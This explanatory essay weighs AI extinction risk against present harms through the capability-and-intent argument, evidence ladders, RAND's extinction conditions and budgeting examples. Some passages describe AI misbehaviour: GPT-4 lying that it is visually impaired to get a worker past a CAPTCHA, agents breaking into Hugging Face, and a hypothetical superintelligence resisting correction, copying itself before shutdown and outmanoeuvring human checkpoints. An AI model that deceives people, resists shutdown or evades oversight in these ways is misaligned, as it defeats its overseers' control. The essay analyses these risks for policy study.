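# How to weigh hypothetical existential risks from AI against present harms

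## The argument for putting present harms first

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already harm people, and some leading AI researchers think future systems could kill everyone. Legislators, regulators and funders have to decide how much money, law and attention to give each problem. A common argument is that today's harms should come first because extinction is hypothetical and would require both great power and ill will. Medical ethicists, journalists and a well-known cognitive scientist defend this view. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, is among those who oppose it.

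An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in much this way in 2002, according to *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024). The paper gives the example of an autonomous AI system that overwhelms humanity and wipes it out. Some people could survive an existential catastrophe, because a world in which AI systems permanently held power over humans would meet the second part of the definition.

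A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or social breakdown from which humanity could recover. If a terrorist group used an AI system to help design a virus that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Writers often don't distinguish the two. Jecker and colleagues list nuclear weapons and climate change as existential risks, though humanity could survive most of the damage they describe, such as famine and millions of deaths.

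A present harm is damage that AI systems are already doing to people. For example, the Dutch tax authority relied on AI-generated risk profiles when it wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large repayments. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reports that this pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty.

### The argument in five steps

1. Extinction caused by AI is hypothetical.
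2. It would require capability and malicious intent together.
3. Laws and treaties deter those who have both.
4. Present harms are certain.
5. Resources are limited.

So present harms should come first.

Step 1 depends on what "hypothetical" means. A risk is hypothetical if the harm has not yet occurred and the path to it is partly conjecture. Extinction by AI fits that description, but so does an all-out nuclear war, which governments work hard to prevent. Calling a risk hypothetical therefore settles little, and a decision-maker also has to judge how much of the path is conjecture and how much people have already observed.

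Step 2 is about capability and intent. Capability is the means to carry out a harmful act, including knowledge, materials and access. Intent is the aim of causing the harm, whether held by a person, a group or a state. The step is plausible for misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, and there the question is how likely one actor is to have both. It fits badly with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not want. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, rests the basic case for existential risk on misalignment. In his scenario, people build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control, and its goals turn out to differ from theirs. This can end badly even if nobody wishes anyone harm, so Step 2 also depends on whether a catastrophe can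 happen without malice.

A defender could answer that the machine's own aims count as intent. That supports step 2 but undermines step 3, because prison sentences and treaties do not deter a machine. Law could still bind the company that builds it, but that would be safety regulation, which someone would have to write, fund and enforce. Such regulation is much of what people worried about extinction are asking for.

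For human wrongdoers, step 3 depends on how well law stops the rare actor who has both the means and the intent to cause extinction. The law's average effect on ordinary offenders is a poor guide, since a single failure could be catastrophic. Steps 1 to 3 together are meant to show that extinction is unlikely. Estimating its probability takes a further judgement, because "unlikely" could mean anything from one in ten to one in a billion.

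Step 4 is true in the sense that the harms have happened and are still happening, but it does not show how much of the harm another million dollars would prevent. Certainty alone also does not determine whether a sure but limited harm should come before a small chance that everyone dies. That depends on a rule for comparing the two, which the five steps do not include.

Step 5 is true of any budget, but the argument depends on the stronger distraction claim, that concern about existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Häggström points out that this claim holds if the two causes draw on a fixed pool, but may fail if alarm about one makes the pool grow. Only evidence can show which is the case, and a board that accepts the claim still has to decide how to divide its budget.

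### How the dispute became public

In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Hinton left Google that spring to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. On 15 May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both of the Oxford Internet Institute, answered that experts had been warning for years about risks that were "real and here now", and urged people to attend to today's problems.

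Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders of Meta had not signed. On the page hosting the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the deliberately brief statement was meant to open up discussion.

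The sentence compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not rank extinction above discrimination, fraud or any other present harm of AI, and the Center for AI Safety wrote in the same press release that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing to people. Critics objected more to where the public's attention was going than to the wording.

In June the editors of *Nature* made that objection in a headline, telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. They ended by calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asking for serious discussion of "actual risks". Price and Connelly (2023) quote the editorial in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*, and say the editors dismissed the danger without the expertise to do so. They also quote a July *Washington Post* article that called extinction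 by AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

By then the dispute had two named camps: AI ethics, where people mostly study bias, misinformation, privacy and similar effects of current systems, and AI safety, where they mostly study how to keep much more capable systems under human control. Häggström, who openly leans towards AI safety, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls in the literature came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side. Hinton had ranked the loss of human control as the more serious threat, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent action.

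### Three positions

Jecker and colleagues, a group of bioethicists and philosophers, argue that headlines about existential risk draw attention away from immediate threats. They list five: algorithmic bias, false statements that AI systems produce with confidence, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Their evidence includes a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. They also see a conflict of interest when people who profit from AI lead the public debate about its ethics.

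They also argue that if nuclear war, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to end humanity, it is inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about the others. They assume this comparison holds but don't estimate the likelihoods. And if the argument succeeds, it supports more work on nuclear weapons and infections rather than more work on biased software.

Their conclusion is milder than their opening. They ask for a view that takes existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns, which comes close to wanting both addressed. The public versions were blunter. The press office headlined its account *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, and *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a blog post on the paper, recommends working with the people AI has left behind instead of looking to the distant future.

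In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published in autumn 2026, the science writer Philip Ball accepts that the researchers who warn of extinction are sincere, but finds no method behind their numbers. Ball argues that fraud, sexual images of children, breach of copyright and political deepfakes need urgent legislation. Talk of extinction may provide a convenient smokescreen for these harms, whether or not anyone intends it, a point Ball credits to the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which Ball published a few weeks later, argues that the real fault lies in the framing, because the AI industry set the terms of the debate and journalists assumed that the people who build a technology know best what it will do. Ball is mainly attacking step 1, and the scarce resource in this argument is the attention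 of lawmakers and the press more than money.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, challenges step 2. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he complains that he has never seen a careful account of how a machine with both the motive to destroy humanity and superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond human ones, would kill every last person. This objection applies to extinction but is much weaker against a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Marcus also thinks that a decade of doom talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, which would itself be a present harm. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), published six weeks later, lists current harms, including deepfake pornography, phishing and a wave of hacking in October. It also notes that the effects on employment had so far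 been more modest than some people expected.

The 2023 signatories consider reducing the risk of extinction one global priority among others. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, goes further, arguing that it ought to be "an overriding priority" because all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

The view that AI could kill everyone reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a post that drew over 150 million views within two days, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) credits Coxon with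 giving up Anthropic shares on leaving, which removes one motive for exaggeration. But Forlini objects that the post named no project to shut down, no incident that managers had ignored and no law to pass. Without such details, a regulator can treat the post as little more than evidence of what some insiders believe.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. TechSpot reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves, a qualification that much of the coverage omitted. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports a warning from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, that without better methods people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence,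 and that "most people could die". A permanent loss of control would probably be an existential catastrophe even if most people lived, while the deaths of most people would not necessarily be one.

In 2024, Jecker and colleagues could write about existential risk as a matter for the distant future. Coxon and Hubinger are talking about the next four to ten years, so a reply to them has to dispute the forecast itself. Marcus disputes its timing in a first reaction, which Marshall reproduces in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, but finds Coxon's picture of how people in the laboratories think plausible.

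Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the 2023 statement and gather its signatures, reject the choice between the two concerns because they trace both to the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. For example, a health-care program meant to direct care to the neediest patients measured need by past spending, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. The other is competition with little accountability, which rewards companies for releasing systems before checking them. If Brauner and Chan are right, independent audits, public oversight of computing power and more money for safety research would help with both concerns. They concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and where they do, shared causes don't help decide how to divide a budget.

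AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, takes a middle position on whether present harms should come first. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and want strong guardrails for an uncertain future, but focus their own work on current systems, rights and accountability. They think the two concerns could in principle support each other, unless one side treats extinction as so much worse than everything else that no present harm can ever weigh against it.

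### An invented fund

Almost everyone in this dispute says that both problems deserve some attention, but they disagree about what to fund when there is too little money for both. In an invented example, a legislature creates a public fund of $100 million a year to reduce harm from AI. The fund's board receives applications worth $140 million for work on present harms: legal aid for people whom automated systems have wrongly accused, audits of hospital and hiring software, and help for victims of deepfake fraud. Applications for work on catastrophic and existential risks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing whether AI systems resist being shut down, come to another $60 million. The board can fund only half of the $200 million requested.

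One member sets out the five steps and moves that present harms come first. The motion could mean strict priority, under which the board funds every sound application on present harms before it gives anything to the larger risks. Those applications exceed the budget, so present harms would receive all $100 million this year and in every year that demand stays as high. The motion could also mean a guaranteed minimum, say $50 million for present harms, with the other $50 million open to both. Or it could mean only that present harms get the larger share. For example, $70 million for present harms and $30 million for the larger risks would meet half of each set of applications.

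A member who thinks steps 1 to 3 are probably right could vote for the minimum or the larger share without contradiction. Voting for strict priority requires much more confidence, because it leaves no money for the possibility that one of those steps is wrong.

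## Working out in what sense a risk is hypothetical

People who call extinction by AI hypothetical may mean that it has never happened, that the technology does not exist yet, that nobody has observed the mechanism, that nobody knows the probability, or that it is merely conceivable. Each meaning has different implications for how much to spend on preventing it, and only the last is a good reason to spend nothing.

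### Five meanings of "hypothetical"

Extinction by AI has never happened, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. That does not make the risk small, and a harm does not deserve priority just because it has happened before. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argues for putting present harms first, but it defends spending relatively little on preventing a large asteroid strike because one is so unlikely, even though a large asteroid has struck the Earth before.

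Others call a risk hypothetical because the technology that would cause it does not exist yet. Superintelligence, for example, cannot hurt anyone today because nobody has built it. Preparation can wait only if it would take less time than the technology will take to arrive. If superintelligence is ten years away, work on a safeguard that takes four years to develop can wait at most six years, and work on one that takes ten years has to start now to be ready in time.

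A better argument for waiting is that people cannot design some safeguards in advance. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that nobody can design ways of governing a superintelligence before one exists. This is plausible for detailed technical standards, but much less so for a duty to report dangerous incidents or for tests of whether today's systems obey a shutdown command.

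Sometimes a risk is called hypothetical because nobody has seen its mechanism work. An example is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. An AI system would redesign itself, use its greater ability to redesign itself again, and soon far surpass people. Every scenario that depends on this cycle fails if the cycle stalls, so the lack of observations is a reason for doubt. It is also a reason to fund experiments, which could save a great deal of money if they show that the cycle stalls and would provide a warning if they show that it works.

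"Hypothetical" can also mean that nobody knows the probability. Ball, for example, complains that the extinction estimates have no method behind them. If Ball is right, the true risk could be lower or higher than the estimates. A critic who says nobody can estimate the risk cannot consistently call it negligible. Richards and colleagues avoid this inconsistency, because they call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "an extremely unlikely scenario" and give reasons that others can check.

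A story is merely conceivable if someone can tell it without contradiction but cannot explain how it would come about. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, an imaginary doomsday machine that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamperproof". People can invent endless stories like this, and many have opposites, such as one in which safety research causes the disaster. A board can therefore reasonably allocate nothing to them.

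Arguments often go wrong by switching between meanings of "hypothetical". For example, a speaker points out that AI has never caused human extinction, which nobody disputes, and then treats such an extinction as merely conceivable, which needs a separate argument.

### A ladder of evidence

Instead of sorting risks into real and hypothetical, a decision-maker can ask how much evidence each claim has behind it. The ladder has five rungs:

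1. Conceivable: people can tell the story without contradiction.
2. Mechanism described: someone has set out the steps in enough detail for a critic to attack one of them.
3. Component demonstrated: at least one step has worked in a laboratory or on a computer.
4. Precursor seen: a smaller real event has shown part of the path.
5. Harm occurred.

This is where five claims about AI stand in December 2026:

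| Claim | Highest rung | Evidence | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions wrongly punish people on a large scale | Harm occurred | The Dutch tax authority's false accusations of fraud | Nothing is missing |
| People lose control of AI systems for good | Precursor seen | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 | Agents that people cannot shut down |
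| AI systems take over AI research | Precursor seen | Agents do research tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic under human direction | Research that runs without people |
| A small group kills many people with a chemical weapon that AI helped to design | Component demonstrated | A drug-discovery program produced designs for possible weapons | A mass killing with such a weapon |
| A superintelligence kills everyone | Mechanism described, in part | Philosophers have set out how control could fail | Superintelligence, and a way to kill every last person |

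The entry on chemical weapons is based on a 2022 experiment that Swoboda and colleagues describe. Researchers used an AI system built to find medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. These were only designs on a computer, so someone would still have to make the substance and release it.

Swoboda and colleagues also set out the usual path to a rogue superintelligence. People cannot specify exactly what they want, so the system's goal differs from theirs. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to keep itself running and to gather resources. It improves itself until it is far more capable than people, resists their attempts to correct it, and outmanoeuvres them. Each step is specific enough to dispute, but the account explains how people would lose control much better than how everyone would die. Marcus complains about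 this gap, and might put the last claim in the table on the bottom rung.

A claim with several steps can be no better supported than its weakest step. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence about control, but not evidence that an AI system could kill eight billion people. It would also be a mistake to dismiss what people have learned about control because the claim about extinction as a whole remains speculative.

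The rungs record what people have observed, not how likely or how bad a harm is. For extinction, evidence from the top rung would also come too late to act on. A legislature can wait until an automated system has wrongly accused people, then compensate them and fix the system. Nobody would be left to do either after an extinction, so any action to prevent one has to rest on evidence from lower rungs.

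### Checkpoints before a catastrophe

Richards and colleagues ask what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to turn from a purely hypothetical threat into a realistic one. When one species has wiped out another, they write, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. AI systems do none of these today, and before they could, people would pass "checkpoints" where they could see the danger and step in.

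AI systems would have to be able to manage without people before competing with them for resources. Machines would have to do the mining and shipping, build the power stations and chip factories, and lay the cables. Until then, Richards and colleagues argue, a superintelligence would recognise that it needs people and try to preserve them. They expect full automation of the economy to take a long time, because robotics advances much more slowly than software, and they count each major step towards it as a checkpoint.

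An AI system cannot hunt people, but it could kill large numbers if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. A government would first have to build such weapons, and Richards and colleagues would do everything possible to stop that, with or without superintelligence.

They consider AI's carbon emissions small next to those of construction or transport. Any growth in AI's energy use is also another point at which people could intervene, since data centres "do not build themselves". A superintelligence might persuade people to build power stations or deploy weapons on its behalf. In response, they propose fighting the manipulation that already exists by teaching people about AI and developing tools against scams.

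Since 2023 the world has come closer to some of these checkpoints than to others. People still run the mines, ships and chip factories, so a fully automated economy remains far off. No government has announced giving an AI system autonomous control of nuclear or biological weapons. But a government might keep that secret, so this checkpoint is hard to use for legislators or funders without security clearance.

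The checkpoint on infrastructure has been less of a barrier. People do decide whether to build data centres, but they have built many. El Louadi, who regards the boom as a financial bubble, estimates that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Companies spent this money because they expected to profit from it, without a superintelligence having to manipulate them.

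Part of the risk of AI manipulating people has been demonstrated. The think tank Brookings' 2025 commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* recounts a test in which researchers told the language model GPT-4 to hire a person to get past a website's check for human visitors, but gave it no guidance on how to do so. The model pretended to be a human with impaired vision, and the worker it hired believed it.

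Richards and colleagues assumed superintelligence for the sake of argument and looked for checkpoints between it and extinction. They named none on the way to superintelligence, such as AI systems beginning to do AI research. The largest change since 2023 concerns these earlier checkpoints.

### Whether checkpoints come too late

Swoboda and colleagues base their objection on this gap. They divide the checkpoints into those before superintelligence and those after, and think the later ones offer little protection. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software. It could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons facilities instead of waiting for access, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off. A fully automated economy would be a poor warning sign if a superintelligence were already influencing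 the people who had to act on it.

This objection is strong if a system far better than people at nearly everything appears suddenly. It is weaker if abilities grow step by step, because people would first see less capable systems try the same things and fail. Persuasion and hacking also can't by themselves mine copper or run a chip factory, so a superintelligence might still depend on people for years. But it would also be an existential catastrophe if a system permanently took control and kept people as workers.

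That leaves the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. Pinker's advice is simply not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this works only if people recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and then agree to stop. They doubt both. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and methods for looking inside them can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. On agreement, they note that not one leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the open letter of March 2023 called for. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.)

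Events in 2026 bear on both doubts. METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July, almost four months earlier, was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which would mean that the company did not recognise the crossing when it happened.

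After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In August the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the training OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. People noticed a danger and intervened, as Richards and colleagues said they would, but total training activity barely changed.

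### How a reason for waiting expires

The July 2025 Brookings commentary accepts that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous and that the laboratories will eventually have to deal with the risk. But it advises policymakers and researchers to devote most of their time and energy to more urgent harms. It argues that there is "plenty of time" because AI systems would reach superintelligence by improving themselves, and there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

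It gives other reasons for expecting slow progress. Larger training runs seemed to be producing smaller gains, and OpenAI's latest large model, GPT-4.5, was only a modest improvement. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Those researchers could still prove right, but the premise about research agents quickly went out of date.

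*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its products, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. Before June that ratio was below one. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

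These are the companies' own figures, and both companies gain from looking advanced. The figures also measure activity more than progress. Anthropic reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code, but Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has explained why they need not be doing research much faster. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and the other half has not sped up, even instant coding would only double the pace.

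METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence, because outsiders spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in the preceding year and a half. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

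The uncertainty is large. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers cannot check the conclusion. Choosing a promising research question is harder to score than a well-specified task, and progress on it may be slower.

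Even on a cautious reading, agents that complete research tasks lasting several days have passed the level of a technician. A claim that supported waiting in July 2025 was false fourteen months later. Present harms may still deserve most of the money, but that claim is no longer a reason to think so.

People have revised confident judgements about AI before. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed the extinction scenario by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues record that by 2023 Schmidt was also warning of an existential risk, though mainly from malicious use.

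### The sceptics' reply

El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, argued in November 2025 that no one had yet observed the decisive steps towards catastrophe: sustained self-improvement, a system's independent awareness of its strategic position, and a lethal misalignment that engineers cannot fix. He says that self-improvement experiments produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that people, rather than models, devised every major design advance between 2023 and 2025.

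Much of this still holds. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it does not yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor, and that such a system is not inevitable. In September it rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work, but none of that work as fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

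El Louadi's other evidence now looks weaker. He reports that progress had been smooth, with no sign of acceleration, but METR later dated a speed-up to October 2025, the month before his paper. He also points out that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose sharply. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

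He also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. It should, but only to the extent that we would have expected to see signs of one if it were possible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion is possible. If it is, there was still a 95% chance of seeing no sign of it before 2023, because computers were too weak. Seeing no sign should then lower their confidence only to about 49%. The years since 2023 are a much better test, and their results are mixed.

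El Louadi sorts risks into observable ones, which call for immediate regulation, and speculative ones, which he thinks divert attention. He counts job losses as observable, with more than 300 million jobs "at risk", but that figure is a forecast, not a count of jobs already lost. The two categories also leave no room for partial evidence. A board that used them would have to treat AI self-improvement as speculative until someone observed the complete cycle, even if AI had already begun to speed up research.

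### How fast the slack can disappear

In the invented case of the $100 million fund, suppose that in October 2025 an adviser expected AI systems capable of escaping human control to exist in ten years if progress continued at its usual pace. The fund has an application for $15 million for a four-year project to develop reliable ways of shutting such systems down. On those figures, the board could wait six years and spend the money on present harms in the meantime.

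Suppose the pace of progress doubles at once, in line with METR's central estimate. After one year, two years' worth of progress has gone by and eight years' worth remains. At the doubled pace, that takes four years, exactly as long as the project, so the board has to start immediately. The board can wait about two more years if progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and about four if it is 1.1 times as fast.

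Nobody knows which of these applies, and the adviser's original ten years was a guess. The board could still defer the project, but it would have to record the assumption it relied on and decide in advance what would make it reconsider. A review every five years would be too slow, because at the doubled pace the first review would come four years after the project should have started.

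## Splitting a misuse scenario into capability and intent

Step 2 of the argument for putting present harms first is that AI could cause extinction only if great capability were combined with malicious intent. Security analysts have paired these two factors since the Cold War. In a 1958 article on arms races in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, the political scientist J. David Singer proposed that the threat one state perceives in another is its estimate of the other's capability multiplied by its estimate of the other's intent.

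Because Singer multiplied the two factors, the threat is zero if either factor is zero. France could destroy Brussels with nuclear weapons, but Belgium doesn't prepare for this because France has no wish to do it. Someone who wants to kill millions but has no weapon, skill, money or helpers doesn't threaten millions either. Adding the factors would be wrong because it would make France look dangerous for its arsenal alone.

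Singer was describing what governments perceive, and they can misjudge both factors. The equation also has no units, because nobody can measure ill will on a scale. A version based on probabilities is more usable for a funder. The chance that a group carries out a successful attack in a given year is the chance that it makes a serious attempt, multiplied by the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a violent sect has a 1% chance of making an attempt this year and that such an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The sect's chance of a successful attack this year is then 1 in 100,000.

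Halving either factor halves the result, so a legislature can work on whichever is easier to reduce. But 1 in 100,000 is still more than zero, so anyone who uses Singer's rule to dismiss a threat has to show that one factor is zero or extremely close to it for everybody who might attack.

### Who might have the intent

The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025 that the danger comes from malicious people using AI to do harm. The intent factor is much easier to accept when it depends on human motives rather than a machine's, because everyone knows that some people want to commit mass murder. Huemer proposes a treaty in response, and its value depends on how well law deters such people.

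If Huemer is right, step 2 is less reassuring than it looks. People with murderous intent already exist, so the size of the risk depends mainly on capability, which AI may increase.

Most groups that have killed on a large scale wanted something for the survivors on their own side, such as territory or power. Human extinction would kill the attackers and their families and end their cause. Intent to cause extinction is therefore much rarer than intent to cause a catastrophe, and a board should estimate the two separately.

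States have far more capability than terrorists. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines existential risks that come from people's decisions about AI rather than from AI systems that defy their operators. Martin considers war the biggest of these threats, because wars have clear routes to mass destruction and AI could speed up the development of new weapons. He rates war high for severity and moderate for plausibility, and rates a permanent worldwide dictatorship low for plausibility.

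Martin says these ratings come from initial intuition rather than rigorous evidence. The report started from a 2019 survey in which researchers gave about 40% of the probability to war, misuse and scenarios the survey had not listed. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 out of 7.

A government that starts a war wants to defeat an enemy, and usually doesn't want a global catastrophe. An analyst who asks only whether anyone wants to destroy humanity would therefore score war at zero and miss what Martin considers the largest danger.

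### What extinction would require

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They asked whether an AI system could cause this and left aside whether it would try.

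Their first scenario was nuclear war, and they found no plausible way for it to cause extinction. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but people live in too many places for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.

An engineered pandemic was harder to judge. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* quotes the researchers, who could not tell whether extinction was likely in this scenario but "cannot rule out the possibility".

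The last scenario was deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The researchers judged this a true extinction threat, which could disprove their hypothesis, but they were unsure how AI would be instrumental in it.

Across the scenarios, they concluded that an AI system would need four things to wipe out humanity:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
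2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice the plan;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The first condition is about intent and the other three are about capability. Vermeer writes that the attempt fails if any of the four is missing. The study concludes that extinction is not plausible in these scenarios unless an actor seeks it, and that even then the actor would have to overcome major constraints.

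This is good evidence for step 2 as a claim about extinction. It is much less reassuring about catastrophes, because the researchers deliberately excluded societal collapse and any disaster that some people survive. They studied the three methods mostly one at a time, but acknowledge that a capable attacker might combine several and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

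Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI system with all four abilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". In that case the system would have extinction as its objective even though no person wanted it.

When the attackers are people, they supply the objective and use AI to fill gaps in their capability. The fourth condition is then especially hard to meet, because someone or something has to find the last isolated communities after society has collapsed. The group therefore needs members who survive almost to the end or machines that outlast them.

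Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures reduce capability, so they would help whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

### Multiplying conditions that depend on each other

If RAND's four conditions were independent and each had a 10% chance of being true by 2050 (an invented figure), the chance of all four being true would be 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

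This is correct only if the conditions are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change the probability of the others. RAND's conditions probably depend on each other. An AI system that could deceive people could trick them into giving it control of physical systems, and better robots would help it control those systems and operate without people.

The general rule for four conditions A, B, C and D is:

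P(all four) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Suppose the first condition still has a 10% chance, but if it holds, each of the other three is 70% likely. The chance that all four hold is then 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0343, or about 3.4%, which is 343 times the critic's answer.

In the second calculation, each condition could still have a 10% chance overall, provided the other three had about a 3.3% chance each when the first was false. Four separate estimates of 10% are therefore compatible with a combined probability anywhere from zero, if the conditions never all occur together, to 10%, if they always do. To narrow this range, the critic has to estimate how the conditions affect one another.

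The dependence between capability and intent can also lower the risk. A group fanatical enough to want everyone dead may struggle to recruit competent scientists or keep them quiet. In that case, multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would overstate the danger.

Long chains of conditions raise a similar problem. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) cites the political scientist John Mueller's analysis of the 20 steps terrorists would need to complete to build a nuclear weapon from scratch. Failure or detection at any step would defeat the plot. If a group had an 80% chance of getting through each step, its chance of completing all 20 would be about 1.2%. If it had a 90% chance at each step, its chance of completing all 20 would be about 12%.

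A tool that helped a little with every step could therefore make success ten times as likely. Most specialised tools help with only one or two steps, but a general-purpose AI system might help with many. Groups can also retry a failed step, unless the failure kills them or alerts the police.

### Counting one attacker when there are many

An official may find that a particular group has almost no chance of success and conclude that the public is safe. But the public is exposed to every group at once. If N groups each have a chance p of succeeding in a year, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

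1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − p is the chance that one group fails, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N groups fail.

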